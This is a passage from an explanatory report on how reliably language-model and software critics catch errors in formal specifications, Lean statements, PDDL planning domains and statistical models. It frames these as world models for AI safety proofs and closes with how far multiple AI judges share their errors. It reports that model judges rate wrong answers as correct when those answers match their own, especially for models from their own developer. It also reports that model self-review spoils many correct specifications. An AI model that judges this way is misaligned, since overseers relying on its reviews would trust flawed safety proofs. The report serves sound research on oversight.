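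GPT-5.5 caught the same flaw when it was planted, flagging all 20 statements into which the team had inserted impossible assumptions. The difficulty was therefore in spotting a contradiction that takes some mathematics to see. A contradiction like this in a world model would support a proof that the AI system is safe no matter what the system did. The check also requires a finished proof.

### A faithful translation of a false claim

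The other case has no translation error at all. A problem in *Beyond Compilation* takes a smooth complex function f with f(0) not equal to zero, and claims that some constant C satisfies

|1 − Σ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C |z|ᵐ⁺¹

for every whole number m and every z with |z| ≤ 1, where the sum runs from k = 0 to m. The Lean version says the same thing. The numerical check tried f(z) = eᶻ with m = 1. The sum is then 1 + z, so the left side is |z| and the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². At z = 0.1 that requires C to be at least 10, at z = 0.01 at least 100, and no constant is large enough for every z.

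Every model-based method accepted the statement, including both versions of the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 reviews. In a sense they were right, because the translation is faithful. The claim is false as written but becomes true if f(z)/f(0) replaces the 1, which may be what the problem's author intended.

The handbook contained false claims too. While formalizing it, Mei and Douglas found misprints in three formulas, which the committee that maintains the handbook confirmed and corrected. One formula equated a sum with the wrong theta function. At a test point, the sum is 1.598 and the printed theta function is 0.397.

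A critic that compares a world model with its description can find only the places where the two differ. If the description wrongly says that the door has no lock, a faithful model will have no lock either, and the critic will find no difference. Finding the error requires a test against something outside the description, which evaluating the formula provided here.

### A model judging its own specifications

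Software raises the same problem. If a specification is too weak, a verifier can prove that a program meets it even though the program does the wrong thing. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The specifications were for Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. One part of each specification stated which inputs are valid, and another stated which outputs are correct.

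In one simple example from the paper, a program must find the first position at which a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification can look reasonable but require only that the number be at the reported position. In a search for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, that specification accepts the position of any of the three 20s, so a program that returned the last one would pass verification.

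To catch such errors, the researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on known cases. Many of these cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's solutions. When a hack made a program give a wrong answer, a sound specification had to reject that answer.

In May 2026, gpt5.3-codex produced specifications that passed every test on 57.8% of the problems. On 76.6% of the problems, it passed the tests that check only whether a specification accepts valid behaviour, so nearly a fifth of its specifications accepted the valid behaviour but also some invalid behaviour. The model often found it easier to write the program. When the researchers had it write ordinary Python code for 187 of the problems whose specifications it got wrong, it solved 153.

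The team then asked the same model to judge its own specifications:

| gpt5.3-codex's verdict | Failed at least one test (191) | Passed every test (336) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 49 | 310 |
| Rejected | 142 | 26 |

Its recall was 74% and its false-alarm rate about 8%. The 191 flawed specifications exclude those that did not compile, which need no critic. The count of misses is reliable because each of the 49 missed specifications gets a concrete case wrong. The count of false alarms is less certain. "Good" means only that a specification passed the tests (about 230 per problem on average), so some of the 26 rejections may have been correct.

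### Training a critic for Lean statements

General models can judge formal statements without special training, but older ones did it badly. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 500 statements, each paired with a Lean version. Half of the Lean versions were wrong, including 50 that did not compile. GPT-4o rejected 40% of the wrong versions and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 83%.

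They then trained open models with reinforcement learning on 4,000 expert-labelled examples. The reward was 1 if the model's verdict matched the label and its answer had the right format, and 0 otherwise.

| Critic | Wrong statements rejected, of 250 | Correct statements rejected, of 250 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 188 (75.2%) | 10 (4.0%) | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 214 (85.6%) | 29 (11.6%) | 87.0% |
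| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 207 (82.8%) | 11 (4.4%) | 89.2% |

After training, the model caught 26 more wrong statements but also raised 19 more false alarms. Part of this change came from rejecting more statements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was still more accurate than the trained model. FormalAlign, an earlier trained scorer, did much worse in Mei and Douglas's comparison. It flagged 76% of the correct handbook statements and still passed 32 wrong ones.

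The trained critic was more impressive when used to guide retries. On 50 competition problems, a small translation model wrote a correct Lean statement 38% of the time on its first try. When it retried until Lean accepted the statement, 54% were correct, and when it retried until both Lean and the critic accepted it, 84% were. People checked all the results. The critic was catching incorrect statements that compiled.

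Retrying until a critic accepts a statement raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. If a critic passes 14.4% of wrong statements and the writer can't produce a correct one, the chance that a wrong one passes within ten independent tries is 1 − 0.856¹⁰, or about 79%. Peng and colleagues allowed up to 200 tries when they used the method to build a collection of 285,957 statements. They added a stricter critic at the end, but when people checked statements from the largest source, which supplied 70% of the collection, only 73% were correct by the graders' strict standard. A team that generates world models in bulk and keeps the ones a critic passes should still expect many more errors than the critic's miss rate suggests.

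### Splitting the verdict into parts

In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) had an ordinary language model score nine properties of a formal statement separately, rather than training a better judge. The properties include whether the quantifiers ("for all", "there exists"), constants and operators match the original. The same model scores all nine, though the paper calls the method an ensemble of judges. A proof checker tests whether the formal statement is well-formed, and a formula averages the results.

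The narrow questions target errors that are easy to overlook in a general reading. One published problem, written in the formal language Isabelle, is meant to state that the minimum value of an expression is 12, but it states only that the expression is never below 12, not that it ever equals 12. Another, written in Lean, omits a minus sign. It states that the greatest lower bound of a set A equals the least upper bound of −A, when it should be the negative of that bound.

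The researchers scored the method by how well it agreed with two evaluators, who both ranked three formal versions of each of 100 statements. On the easier 50 statements, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the first evaluator on 73% of pairs when it gave nine separate scores and 60% when it gave one overall verdict. The two evaluators agreed with each other on only 70% of those pairs, about the same rate as the model with nine scores. The separate scores gave the best agreement on pairs in 17 of 20 comparisons.

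Agreement on rankings doesn't measure recall, however, and the study doesn't count the flawed statements that one judge passes but nine questions catch. LeanScorer's results are more informative because it tests GPT-5.5 both ways. Judging the handbook statements by component cut GPT-5.5's misses from 28 to 10 but raised its false alarms from 32 to 99. Misses also fell and false alarms rose on the other two labelled sets. Checking puzzle solutions step by step had the same drawback in 2023.

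### Writing the specification twice

Another way to look for errors, without a critic, is to have a model write a specification several times and compare the versions. If most agree, the majority may be right, but models tend to repeat their own mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small task in which a program must return the largest position at which a list goes down, or −1 if it never does. When Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications, only five were correct and eight shared an error that permits −1 even when the list does go down, so a vote would pick the wrong specification.

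Their method, published in October 2026, forces the model to express the same idea in two different ways:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary formal logic.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both can express every draft, but the pieces fit together differently, so the model can't write a draft in one language and copy its structure into the other.
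3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, looks for a pair, one from each language, that mean exactly the same thing. The method accepts only specifications with such a match.

On the list task, this accepted the correct specification. The table gives results on two sets of programming problems, averaged over three model settings. A specification again counts as correct only if it passes tests, which means accepting known good outputs and rejecting the outputs of every buggy program the researchers tried.

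| Method | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | HumanEval+: tasks with any accepted | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with any accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58% | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Translation to English and back | 55% | 65% | 29% | 52% |
| Two languages | 67% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

Even the best method accepts a wrong specification a third of the time on the easier set and more often on the harder one, and it returns nothing for most tasks. Returning nothing is sometimes appropriate, because the first drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Methods that accept something for half the tasks must therefore often be accepting errors. Using two languages reduced the share of pairs of wrong specifications that were wrong in the same way,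 from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+ and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench.

Dai and colleagues did not test the method against a critic that reads the specification, so these figures can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 90%. The method does find ambiguous requests that a single judge could easily miss. One task asks whether any rotation of one word occurs inside another, without saying what to do if the word to rotate is empty. In that case, the correct output was "yes" under all ten specifications in one language and "no" under eight of ten in the other, so either group alone would have suggested strong agreement.

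The remaining errors on HumanEval+ seem mostly to make specifications too strict. Accepted specifications that allowed every good output rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs, so few of them were too loose. People usually notice when a program specification is too strict, because a correct program fails verification. For safety proofs, a world model that is too strict is more dangerous than one that is too loose, because it rules out events that can happen, as with the lock that could be forced open.

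### When a reviewed statement changes

A review can also become invalid without anyone noticing. Che and colleagues give the example of a function called clamp, which moves a number into the range from a lower to an upper limit. Swapping the order of two operations inside it doesn't change the result when the lower limit is below the upper one, but can change it otherwise. With a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 0, clamp returns 5 for the number 7 before the swap and 0 after it. Every proof still compiles, and the theorems that mention clamp keep the same wording, but their meaning has changed.

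The ProofPatch tool records what a reviewed statement depended on and sends the review back if any of it changes. On 229 pairs of successive versions of Lean's mathematics library, it sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated reviews. Methods that compare only the text either missed at least 38 of those or sent back at least 13 times as many. ProofPatch also gives reviewers mechanical evidence, for example by dropping an assumption and searching for a counterexample. Among 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged using this evidence were unfaithful.

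World models will change often if language models write and repair them. Redefining "unlocked" in the door model would change the meaning of every rule that mentions it, including rules that a critic had already passed and whose text is still the same.

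## 2024–2026: AI review of planning and statistical models of the world

Reviewing planning models, such as the door model, is the closest task researchers have measured to reviewing a world model for a safety proof, but the evidence is limited. Two studies compared a critic's verdicts on planning models with people's judgments, one on 24 models and the other probably on 40. In both, the critic agreed with people only slightly more often than a coin toss. Two larger studies from August and October 2026 measured repair instead of review. In one, the best models recognised most planted errors in well-known domains, but in the other, models that reviewed their own work changed many correct answers to incorrect ones.

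### An action in PDDL

Most of this work uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning models. A PDDL model has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of fact that can be true and the actions that change them. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

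The action below lets a robot unlock a neighbouring place on a grid. It comes from *TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of planning domains. This version omits the conditions that only give each object's type. Names that start with a question mark stand for any object.

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters   (?curpos ?lockpos ?key ?shape)
  :precondition (and (at-robot ?curpos)
                     (conn ?curpos ?lockpos)
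                     (locked ?lockpos)
                     (holding ?key)
                     (key-shape ?key ?shape)
                     (lock-shape ?lockpos ?shape))
  :effect       (and (open ?lockpos)
                     (not (locked ?lockpos))))
```

The preconditions require the robot to be next to a locked place and to hold a key of the right shape. The effects make the place open and no longer locked. Without the `holding` line, this model has the same flaw as the door model with no key. Without the `lock-shape` line, any key opens any lock. Both faulty versions parse, and a planner finds plans with either, so no error message appears.

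Language models often leave out lines like these. Hu and colleagues gave 16 models 101 descriptions that named every action and every kind of fact but deliberately omitted the preconditions and effects. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an F1 score of 57.6% for preconditions against the reference. Only 72.3% of its files parsed, and the rest seem to have counted as zero, so the average for files that parsed was probably about 80%. The team also reviewed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most came from missing preconditions or effects.

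### Two tests of the critic's verdict

In a preliminary experiment published in February 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether a language model could find errors in planning domains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People reviewed the same domains independently. Hu and colleagues call the model reviewer only "the LLM", which may mean Claude 3.5 Sonnet again. They prompted it to compare the domain with its description and gave it examples of errors, such as unlocking a door without holding a key.

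The reviewer's accuracy was 55.0%, its precision 56.2% and its recall 45.0%. The paper doesn't give the number of domains, but these figures fit a set of 40, or a multiple of 40, with half of the domains flawed. With 40 domains, the reviewer would have flagged 16, of which 9 had errors. These counts also give the reported Cohen's kappa of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

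The reviewer's task was probably harder than checking a translation. If the reviewer worked from the benchmark's usual descriptions, which give no preconditions, it had to work out what unlocking requires. A reviewer of an actual world model would often have to do the same.

In September 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested a critic inside a working pipeline (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*). A language model writes a problem file from a correct domain file and an English description of the problem. Software checks that the file parses, that it uses only the domain's vocabulary, and that a planner can find a valid plan. Next, a critic compares the file with the description. If the file fails any of these checks, the writer receives the findings and tries again, with three attempts at most. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model well behind the best by then, was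 both writer and critic.

Rosa and colleagues took 24 of the outputs, spread across simple planning problems and ones with times and quantities, and judged by hand whether each was faithful to its description. The critic agreed with them on 13. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful problems and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. (The paper calls those 3 "false positives", which are misses in the terms used here.)

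| | Hu and colleagues (counts inferred) | Rosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 22 of 40 (55%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Flawed models flagged (recall) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Sound models flagged (false-alarm rate) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Accepted models that were flawed | 11 of 24 (46%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

A pass from either critic lowers the odds of a flaw by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with about 8.5 for a pass from GPT-5.5 on the Lean statements in Mei and Douglas's handbook.

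With so few cases, the 95% intervals are very wide. They run from about 35% to 72% for Rosa and colleagues' 13 in 24, from about 25% to 84% for recall, and from about 26% to 69% for the false-alarm rate. A critic that caught 80% of flawed problems and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones would fall within the recall and false-alarm intervals, and would be fairly useful. The audit is good evidence that this critic was unreliable, but it has too few cases to measure how unreliable.

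In one published case, the description calls for a rover to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The generated file has the sample as its goal but has no instruction to minimise recharges, and the critic accepted it despite this further omission. In another case, one crate rests on a second crate, and the file correctly lists the upper crate as both "clear" and "on" the lower one. The critic called this a contradiction, although "clear" in this domain means only that nothing is on top of the crate.

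The critic had instructions to be conservative about rejecting problems and to accept by default when the automatic checks succeeded. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini rejected nearly half of the faithful problems in the audit, so telling a critic to be cautious is not enough to prevent false alarms.

### Repair that moves away from the reference

A wrong rejection in this pipeline triggers a rewrite. On 60 problems about depots, logistics and satellites, 40 of the first drafts matched the benchmark's reference file, ignoring differences in object names. After repair, only 34 matched. When the writer also saw a worked example, the number of matches fell from 43 to 39. The number of problems the pipeline accepted rose from 24 to 25 without the example and stayed at 29 with it.

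Some of the lost matches may be harmless, because a file can differ from the reference and still be correct. But the critic's false alarms probably caused at least some of the losses, and 11 of the 60 final files in each condition matched the reference but were never accepted.

Rosa and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the false rejections almost disappeared. On Planetarium, a benchmark with software that tests whether two problem files mean the same thing, the pipeline accepted all 59 problems that GPT-5.5 completed from the plain prompt, though 4 were not equivalent to the reference. On the problems with times and quantities, it accepted 59 of 60, of which only 4 matched the reference. That comparison requires the quantity to optimise and every starting number to match, so the gap surely overstates the number of errors.

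Nobody audited these runs by hand, and the stronger models also wrote better files, so a critic had less to reject. The results still suggest that errors shifted from false alarms towards misses, which are worse for someone relying on a proof. This is consistent with the results on mathematical proofs, where most critics also leaned towards accepting.

### Model diagnosis against deterministic diagnosis

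*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, October 2026) compared two ways of repairing specifications that run but are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models wrote the specifications, which covered logic problems, scheduling and other constraint problems, and PDDL planning problems.

In the first method, the model that wrote the specification reviews it, lists possible errors, and then rewrites it. If the specification doesn't run, the model works from the error message instead. The second method, called DRAGO, replaces the model's review with fixed software checks that need no reference answer:

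- **Internal checks** confirm that the specification uses its declared vocabulary and types correctly.
- **Solver probes** run extra tests. For a planning problem, one probe pretends that actions never make a fact false, which can only make a goal easier to reach. If the goal is still out of reach, the problem has no solution.
- **Comparisons with the description** follow fixed rules, such as matching the number of objects the text mentions with the number the file declares.

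A model then writes a repair for that fault, and DRAGO keeps the repair only if it runs and the checks find fewer faults than before.

| | Model diagnosis | Deterministic diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct specifications spoiled, all benchmarks | 1,006 of 8,559 (11.8%) | 110 of 8,528 (1.3%) |
| Planning problems changed from wrong to right, of 2,400 | 159 | 104 |
| Planning problems changed from right to wrong, of 2,400 | 254 | 12 |
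| Wrong logic specifications flagged | 100% | 95.3% |
| Correct logic specifications flagged | 90.6% | 42.6% |

On planning problems, model diagnosis fixed 159 wrong specifications but broke 254 correct ones, a net loss of 95. DRAGO fixed 104 and broke 12, a net gain of 92. The reviewing models found some real errors that DRAGO missed, so someone who could discard the bad rewrites would have gained more from model diagnosis than from DRAGO.

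The last two rows cover 5,020 logic specifications by the two Claude models and show why the rewrites went wrong. A reviewer that flags 90.6% of correct work and 100% of wrong work barely distinguishes the two. The software also had a high false-alarm rate, flagging 42.6% of the correct specifications, but its rule for accepting repairs limited the damage by rejecting 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer.

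Vaccarino and colleagues added that acceptance rule to the model's own review. Average accuracy rose by only about one point, and DRAGO still beat this version in 16 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by about seven points on average. Most of DRAGO's advantage therefore came from better diagnosis. The model's own diagnosis did help overall on the constraint problems, where many first drafts failed to run and error messages identified a specific fault to fix.

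Self-review did more damage because most of the first answers were already correct. Sonnet 4.6 solved 239 of the 300 planning problems (79.7%) on its first try. Only three more were solvable, because the texts of the other 58 contradicted their own reference files. Reviewing its own work could therefore fix at most three answers but spoil up to 239, and it lowered the score to 70.3%.

Those contradictory texts came from faults in how Planetarium generates its descriptions. The faults affect half of the floor-tile problems in the benchmark's test set (3,086 of 6,172), and earlier users had not reported them. A faithful translation of a contradictory text is scored as wrong, so some of the planning problems counted as wrong in the table were faithful translations.

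The comparison tests the weakest form of model review, in which a model checks its own work once, so it may understate what a separate, stronger critic could do. For the logic and constraint problems, a specification counts as correct if it led to the right answer, which a flawed specification can do by luck.

DRAGO can miss an omitted condition, which matters a great deal for world models. Vaccarino and colleagues say that a specification that lacks a condition can still run without errors, leaving DRAGO no failure to diagnose. The unlock action without its `holding` line is an example. The numerical and contradiction checks on Lean statements have similar gaps, so finding an omission still tends to depend on a reader who knows what should be there.

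### Repairing a damaged domain

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, report much better results on a task that depends on that kind of knowledge. They tested 15 language models, most of them open, on 12 domains from international planning competitions. Other researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects in these domains, and the models had to say which lines to add or remove. The score compares those changes with the ones that would restore the original domain.

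In the simpler version of the task, the models saw only the damaged domain. The best model, GLM 5.2, recovered 83% of the needed changes, and 93% of the changes it proposed were right, for an F1 of .87. These figures are averages over the domains. The best model released in 2025 reached an F1 of .53 at its default setting and GPT-4o reached .38, so progress has been quick.

The comparison was a symbolic method that searches for the smallest set of changes that makes some test plans work and others fail at a particular step. This method passes every test by design, but its F1 was .49 because it ignores the meaning of action names. If several equally small sets of changes satisfy the tests, it picks one arbitrarily. A planning model can therefore pass every test and still contain most of its original errors, so it is risky to validate a world model with tests alone.

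GLM 5.2 had the opposite weakness. Its repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in a domain called Thoughtful. Giving the models the test plans didn't improve the best F1, possibly because long plans are hard to reason about and some were too long for the models to read at once, but it did help with passing tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 92% on average and again 6% on Thoughtful, which implies nearly perfect scores on the other eleven domains. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher argue for combining the two methods, so that a language model ranks the plausible repairs and symbolic software guarantees that the tests pass.

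The .87 may not carry over to a new world model. The test used simple planted errors and had only one run per domain. Every domain contained errors, so the test gives no false-alarm rate on sound domains. The competition domains are public, and the models may have seen the originals in training. Names like "unlock" and "holding" also reveal what an action is supposed to require. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one competition domain because its names are deliberately misleading.

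### CriticAL: testing the complaint against data

Planning models usually have definite rules, but many scientific models are statistical. They give a probability for each possible observation, and a critic can compare them with real data. *CriticAL*, by Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), uses this to screen out invented flaws. It works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the experiments) reads the statistical model, written as a program, and a description of the dataset, but not the data. It proposes ways in which the two might disagree.
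2. It writes each proposal as a short Python function that turns a dataset into a single number, called a test statistic.
3. The statistical model, already fitted to the data, generates many simulated datasets. The function runs on all of them and on the real data.
4. The system calculates a p-value, the share of simulated datasets whose number is at least as large as the real one.
5. It makes the p-values stricter to allow for the number of proposals, and discards every proposal whose adjusted value is above a chosen threshold.
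6. A language model explains each surviving discrepancy in words.

In symbols, if T is the test statistic and there are m simulated datasets, then

p = (number of simulated datasets with T(simulated) ≥ T(real)) / m

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In their data, radon depends on the local uranium level and on whether the measurement comes from the basement or the first floor, but the model under review doesn't account for the floor. A useful statistic is the average radon level in basements minus the average on first floors. The observed difference is large, but the difference in the model's simulated data stays near zero because the model leaves out the floor. If none of 1,000 simulated datasets shows a difference as large as the observed one, p is below 0.001 and the system keeps the complaint. If the complaint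 were instead that the model gets the overall average wrong, and 430 of the 1,000 simulated averages were as high as the observed one, p would be 0.43 and the system would drop the complaint.

Without step 5, if the critic made 24 independent complaints about a perfect model, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance threshold would be about 71%. CriticAL uses the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of complaints and keeps that chance at 5% or less.

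In the radon experiment, the system kept 5 of its 20 complaints, 4 of which correctly identified floor as the missing variable. In the fifth, the system noted that the model got the range of radon levels wrong but didn't explain why. An ordinary language-model critic, given the data and the predictions, gave generic advice. When another model revised the program on that advice, it often added every available variable, including the decoys county and soil type.

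Li and colleagues then ran CriticAL on datasets paired with either the correct statistical model or a deliberately faulty one. The share of correct models it wrongly criticised closely followed the chosen threshold, so users can set its false-alarm rate in advance, which is unusual among critics. At every false-alarm rate, it found more real faults than a standard check of averages and variances. On real datasets with expert-written models, revisions based on its criticisms beat the original model by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases.

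Even where the test applies, it confirms only that a number is unusual. It does not check the explanation in step 6, so a real discrepancy can be attributed to the wrong cause. The complaint about the range of radon levels was true, but it led the revising model to add variables indiscriminately. The test also checks only the complaints that the language model proposes, so recall still depends on the model proposing the right ones.

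CriticAL needs the model in symbolic form, a way to simulate data from it, and real observations to compare with the simulations. The world models in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal could meet the first two requirements, since the proposal suggests writing them as probabilistic programs. Observations are harder to get, because a model of how a new AI system will affect its surroundings has to cover events that have never happened, and the rare disasters that a safety proof is meant to exclude leave little data. The data can also come from too narrow a range of situations. For example, if every occupant of a building carries a key, the building's records would agree perfectly with a model that wrongly lets people open the doors without one.

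### Who expects AI review to work, and who doubts it

The more hopeful researchers expect AI review to help as part of a larger process. Few claim that a language model's approval would be enough to make a world model trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for human auditors alongside AI critics. Li and colleagues argue that automated criticism could make AI-run science more reliable, because a statistical test validates both the model and the critique. Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, surveyed about 80 papers and concluded that language models are better used to write planning models than to plan, leaving the planning itself to a verifiable planner. They recommend generating several candidate models and refining them repeatedly, but they also cite evidence that language models plan worse when they iterate on their own feedback.

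Because of their near-chance result, Hu and colleagues scored domains in their benchmark with software rather than with language-model judges. Rosa and colleagues think a critic is useful for prompting repairs but is not a reliable judge of faithfulness by itself, and they call for stronger critics. Vaccarino and colleagues raise the most general doubt, that a reviewer without a reference has to infer errors from the same description and specification that produced them, and so has no firm basis for its objections.

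That argument is strong when the reviewer is the model that made the mistake, but it leaves out knowledge a reviewer may have from elsewhere. GLM 5.2 repaired most of the damaged domains without a description or tests, apparently by drawing on general knowledge of what such actions normally require. A capable critic can presumably supply the missing key the same way. The disagreement is therefore partly about which domains such knowledge covers. It should help with doors, crates and rovers, which appear in many texts, and much less with a novel machine or an institution whose rules nobody has written down.

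The doubts about AI critics also rest on tests of older or smaller models and on self-review, so they are weak evidence about the best critics available in late 2026. The strongest result in favor of AI review comes from errors planted in public planning domains. None of these studies measured how many natural, expert-labelled errors a current leading model misses in planning domains written by another model.

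## 2025–2026: what a second and third critic add

If a critic misses one wrong rule in ten, a second critic may catch some of those. Reviewers of formal world models could therefore ask several language models, ideally from different developers, and investigate every flaw that any of them reports. This helps less if the critics miss the same flaws. The evidence suggests that language models share far more errors than chance would predict, and that adding checks by ordinary software can help more than adding another model.

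### When two critics miss the same flaw

Suppose each of two critics misses a share *m* of real flaws. The chance that both miss a given flaw is

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one critic's misses carry no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. The formula comes from the definition of correlation. Score each critic 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the chance of a joint miss minus m², the variance of each score is m × (1 − m), and *r* is the covariance divided by the variance.

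If each critic misses 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation *r* of 0.5, together they miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%, so the second critic catches fewer than half of the flaws that the first one missed. In the earlier example of a 100-rule world model, 5% of the rules are wrong. If people fix every flaw a critic catches, the chance that no wrong rule remains is about 61% after one critic, 95% after two independent critics, and 76% after two with a correlation of 0.5.

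### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged over pairs of models. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%, respectively.

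Pairs of models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. This complicates assembling a panel of critics, because people would want to pick the most accurate models.

This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula. Random choice is also a lenient baseline, because two unrelated models, or two people, will often pick the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. Still, shared mistakes affected checking when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's. The judge counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

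### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading models acting as judges carry about two effective votes, a result cited in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

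Kohli calculated how strongly each two judges' errors were correlated, averaged the results over all 36 pairs of judges, and got 0.391. The number of effective votes among *k* judges is then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. An average of nine votes with this correlation is about as noisy as an average of 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the number can never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

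Majority voting beat debate in the 2023 experiments on school mathematics, but here the panel of nine judges barely beat its best member, getting 72.0% of the sentence pairs right against 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

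Using judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The average correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair (0.60) was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

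Newer models seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.41 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the joint-miss formula, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 4.8% of items with this correlation and 0.64% without it, a ratio close to the measured figure.

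The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models made so many mistakes that the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5%) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

All of these judges chose among fixed answers rather than listing flaws. The correlation between the flaws that critics miss in a formal model could be higher or lower, and nobody seems to have measured it.

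### The cost in false alarms

If people read every critic's report, the critics' false alarms add up as well. Two critics that each flag a share *a* of sound items together flag

a + (1 − r) × a × (1 − a)

where *r* is now the correlation between their false alarms. When *a* is 10%, the pair flags 19% of sound items if the false alarms are independent and 14.5% if *r* is 0.5. Shared errors therefore limit the extra false alarms as well as the extra catches. Acting only on flags that both critics raise reverses the trade. With a miss rate of 10% and correlations of 0.5, false alarms fall from 10% to 5.5%, but recall also falls, from 90% to 85.5%.

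*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measured how many flawed programs a model auditor caught and how many correct ones it wrongly flagged, using 110 defective Python programs and 150 correct ones. The defective programs had all passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0% and flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings across three model families caught 48.2% and flagged 36.0%.

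Going from eight readings to twenty was a poor tradeoff, adding 20 defective programs and 30 correct ones to the flagged list. Assuming that the twenty include the original eight, the extra twelve flagged 26% of the remaining defective programs and 24% of the remaining correct ones, so a defective program was barely more likely to be flagged than a correct one.

Running the same model again can also raise recall, so a second developer's model has to add more than a second review by the first model would. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of bug-finding in code repositories, five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 had a combined recall of 26.7%, higher than any single run. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compares the two options on 150 errors planted in text and code by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model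 together found 56.7%.

That is a worthwhile gain, but the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better critic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Two Opus reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, while pairs of reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%, so using another developer's model reduced the overlap only moderately. The study has a single author, and a program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

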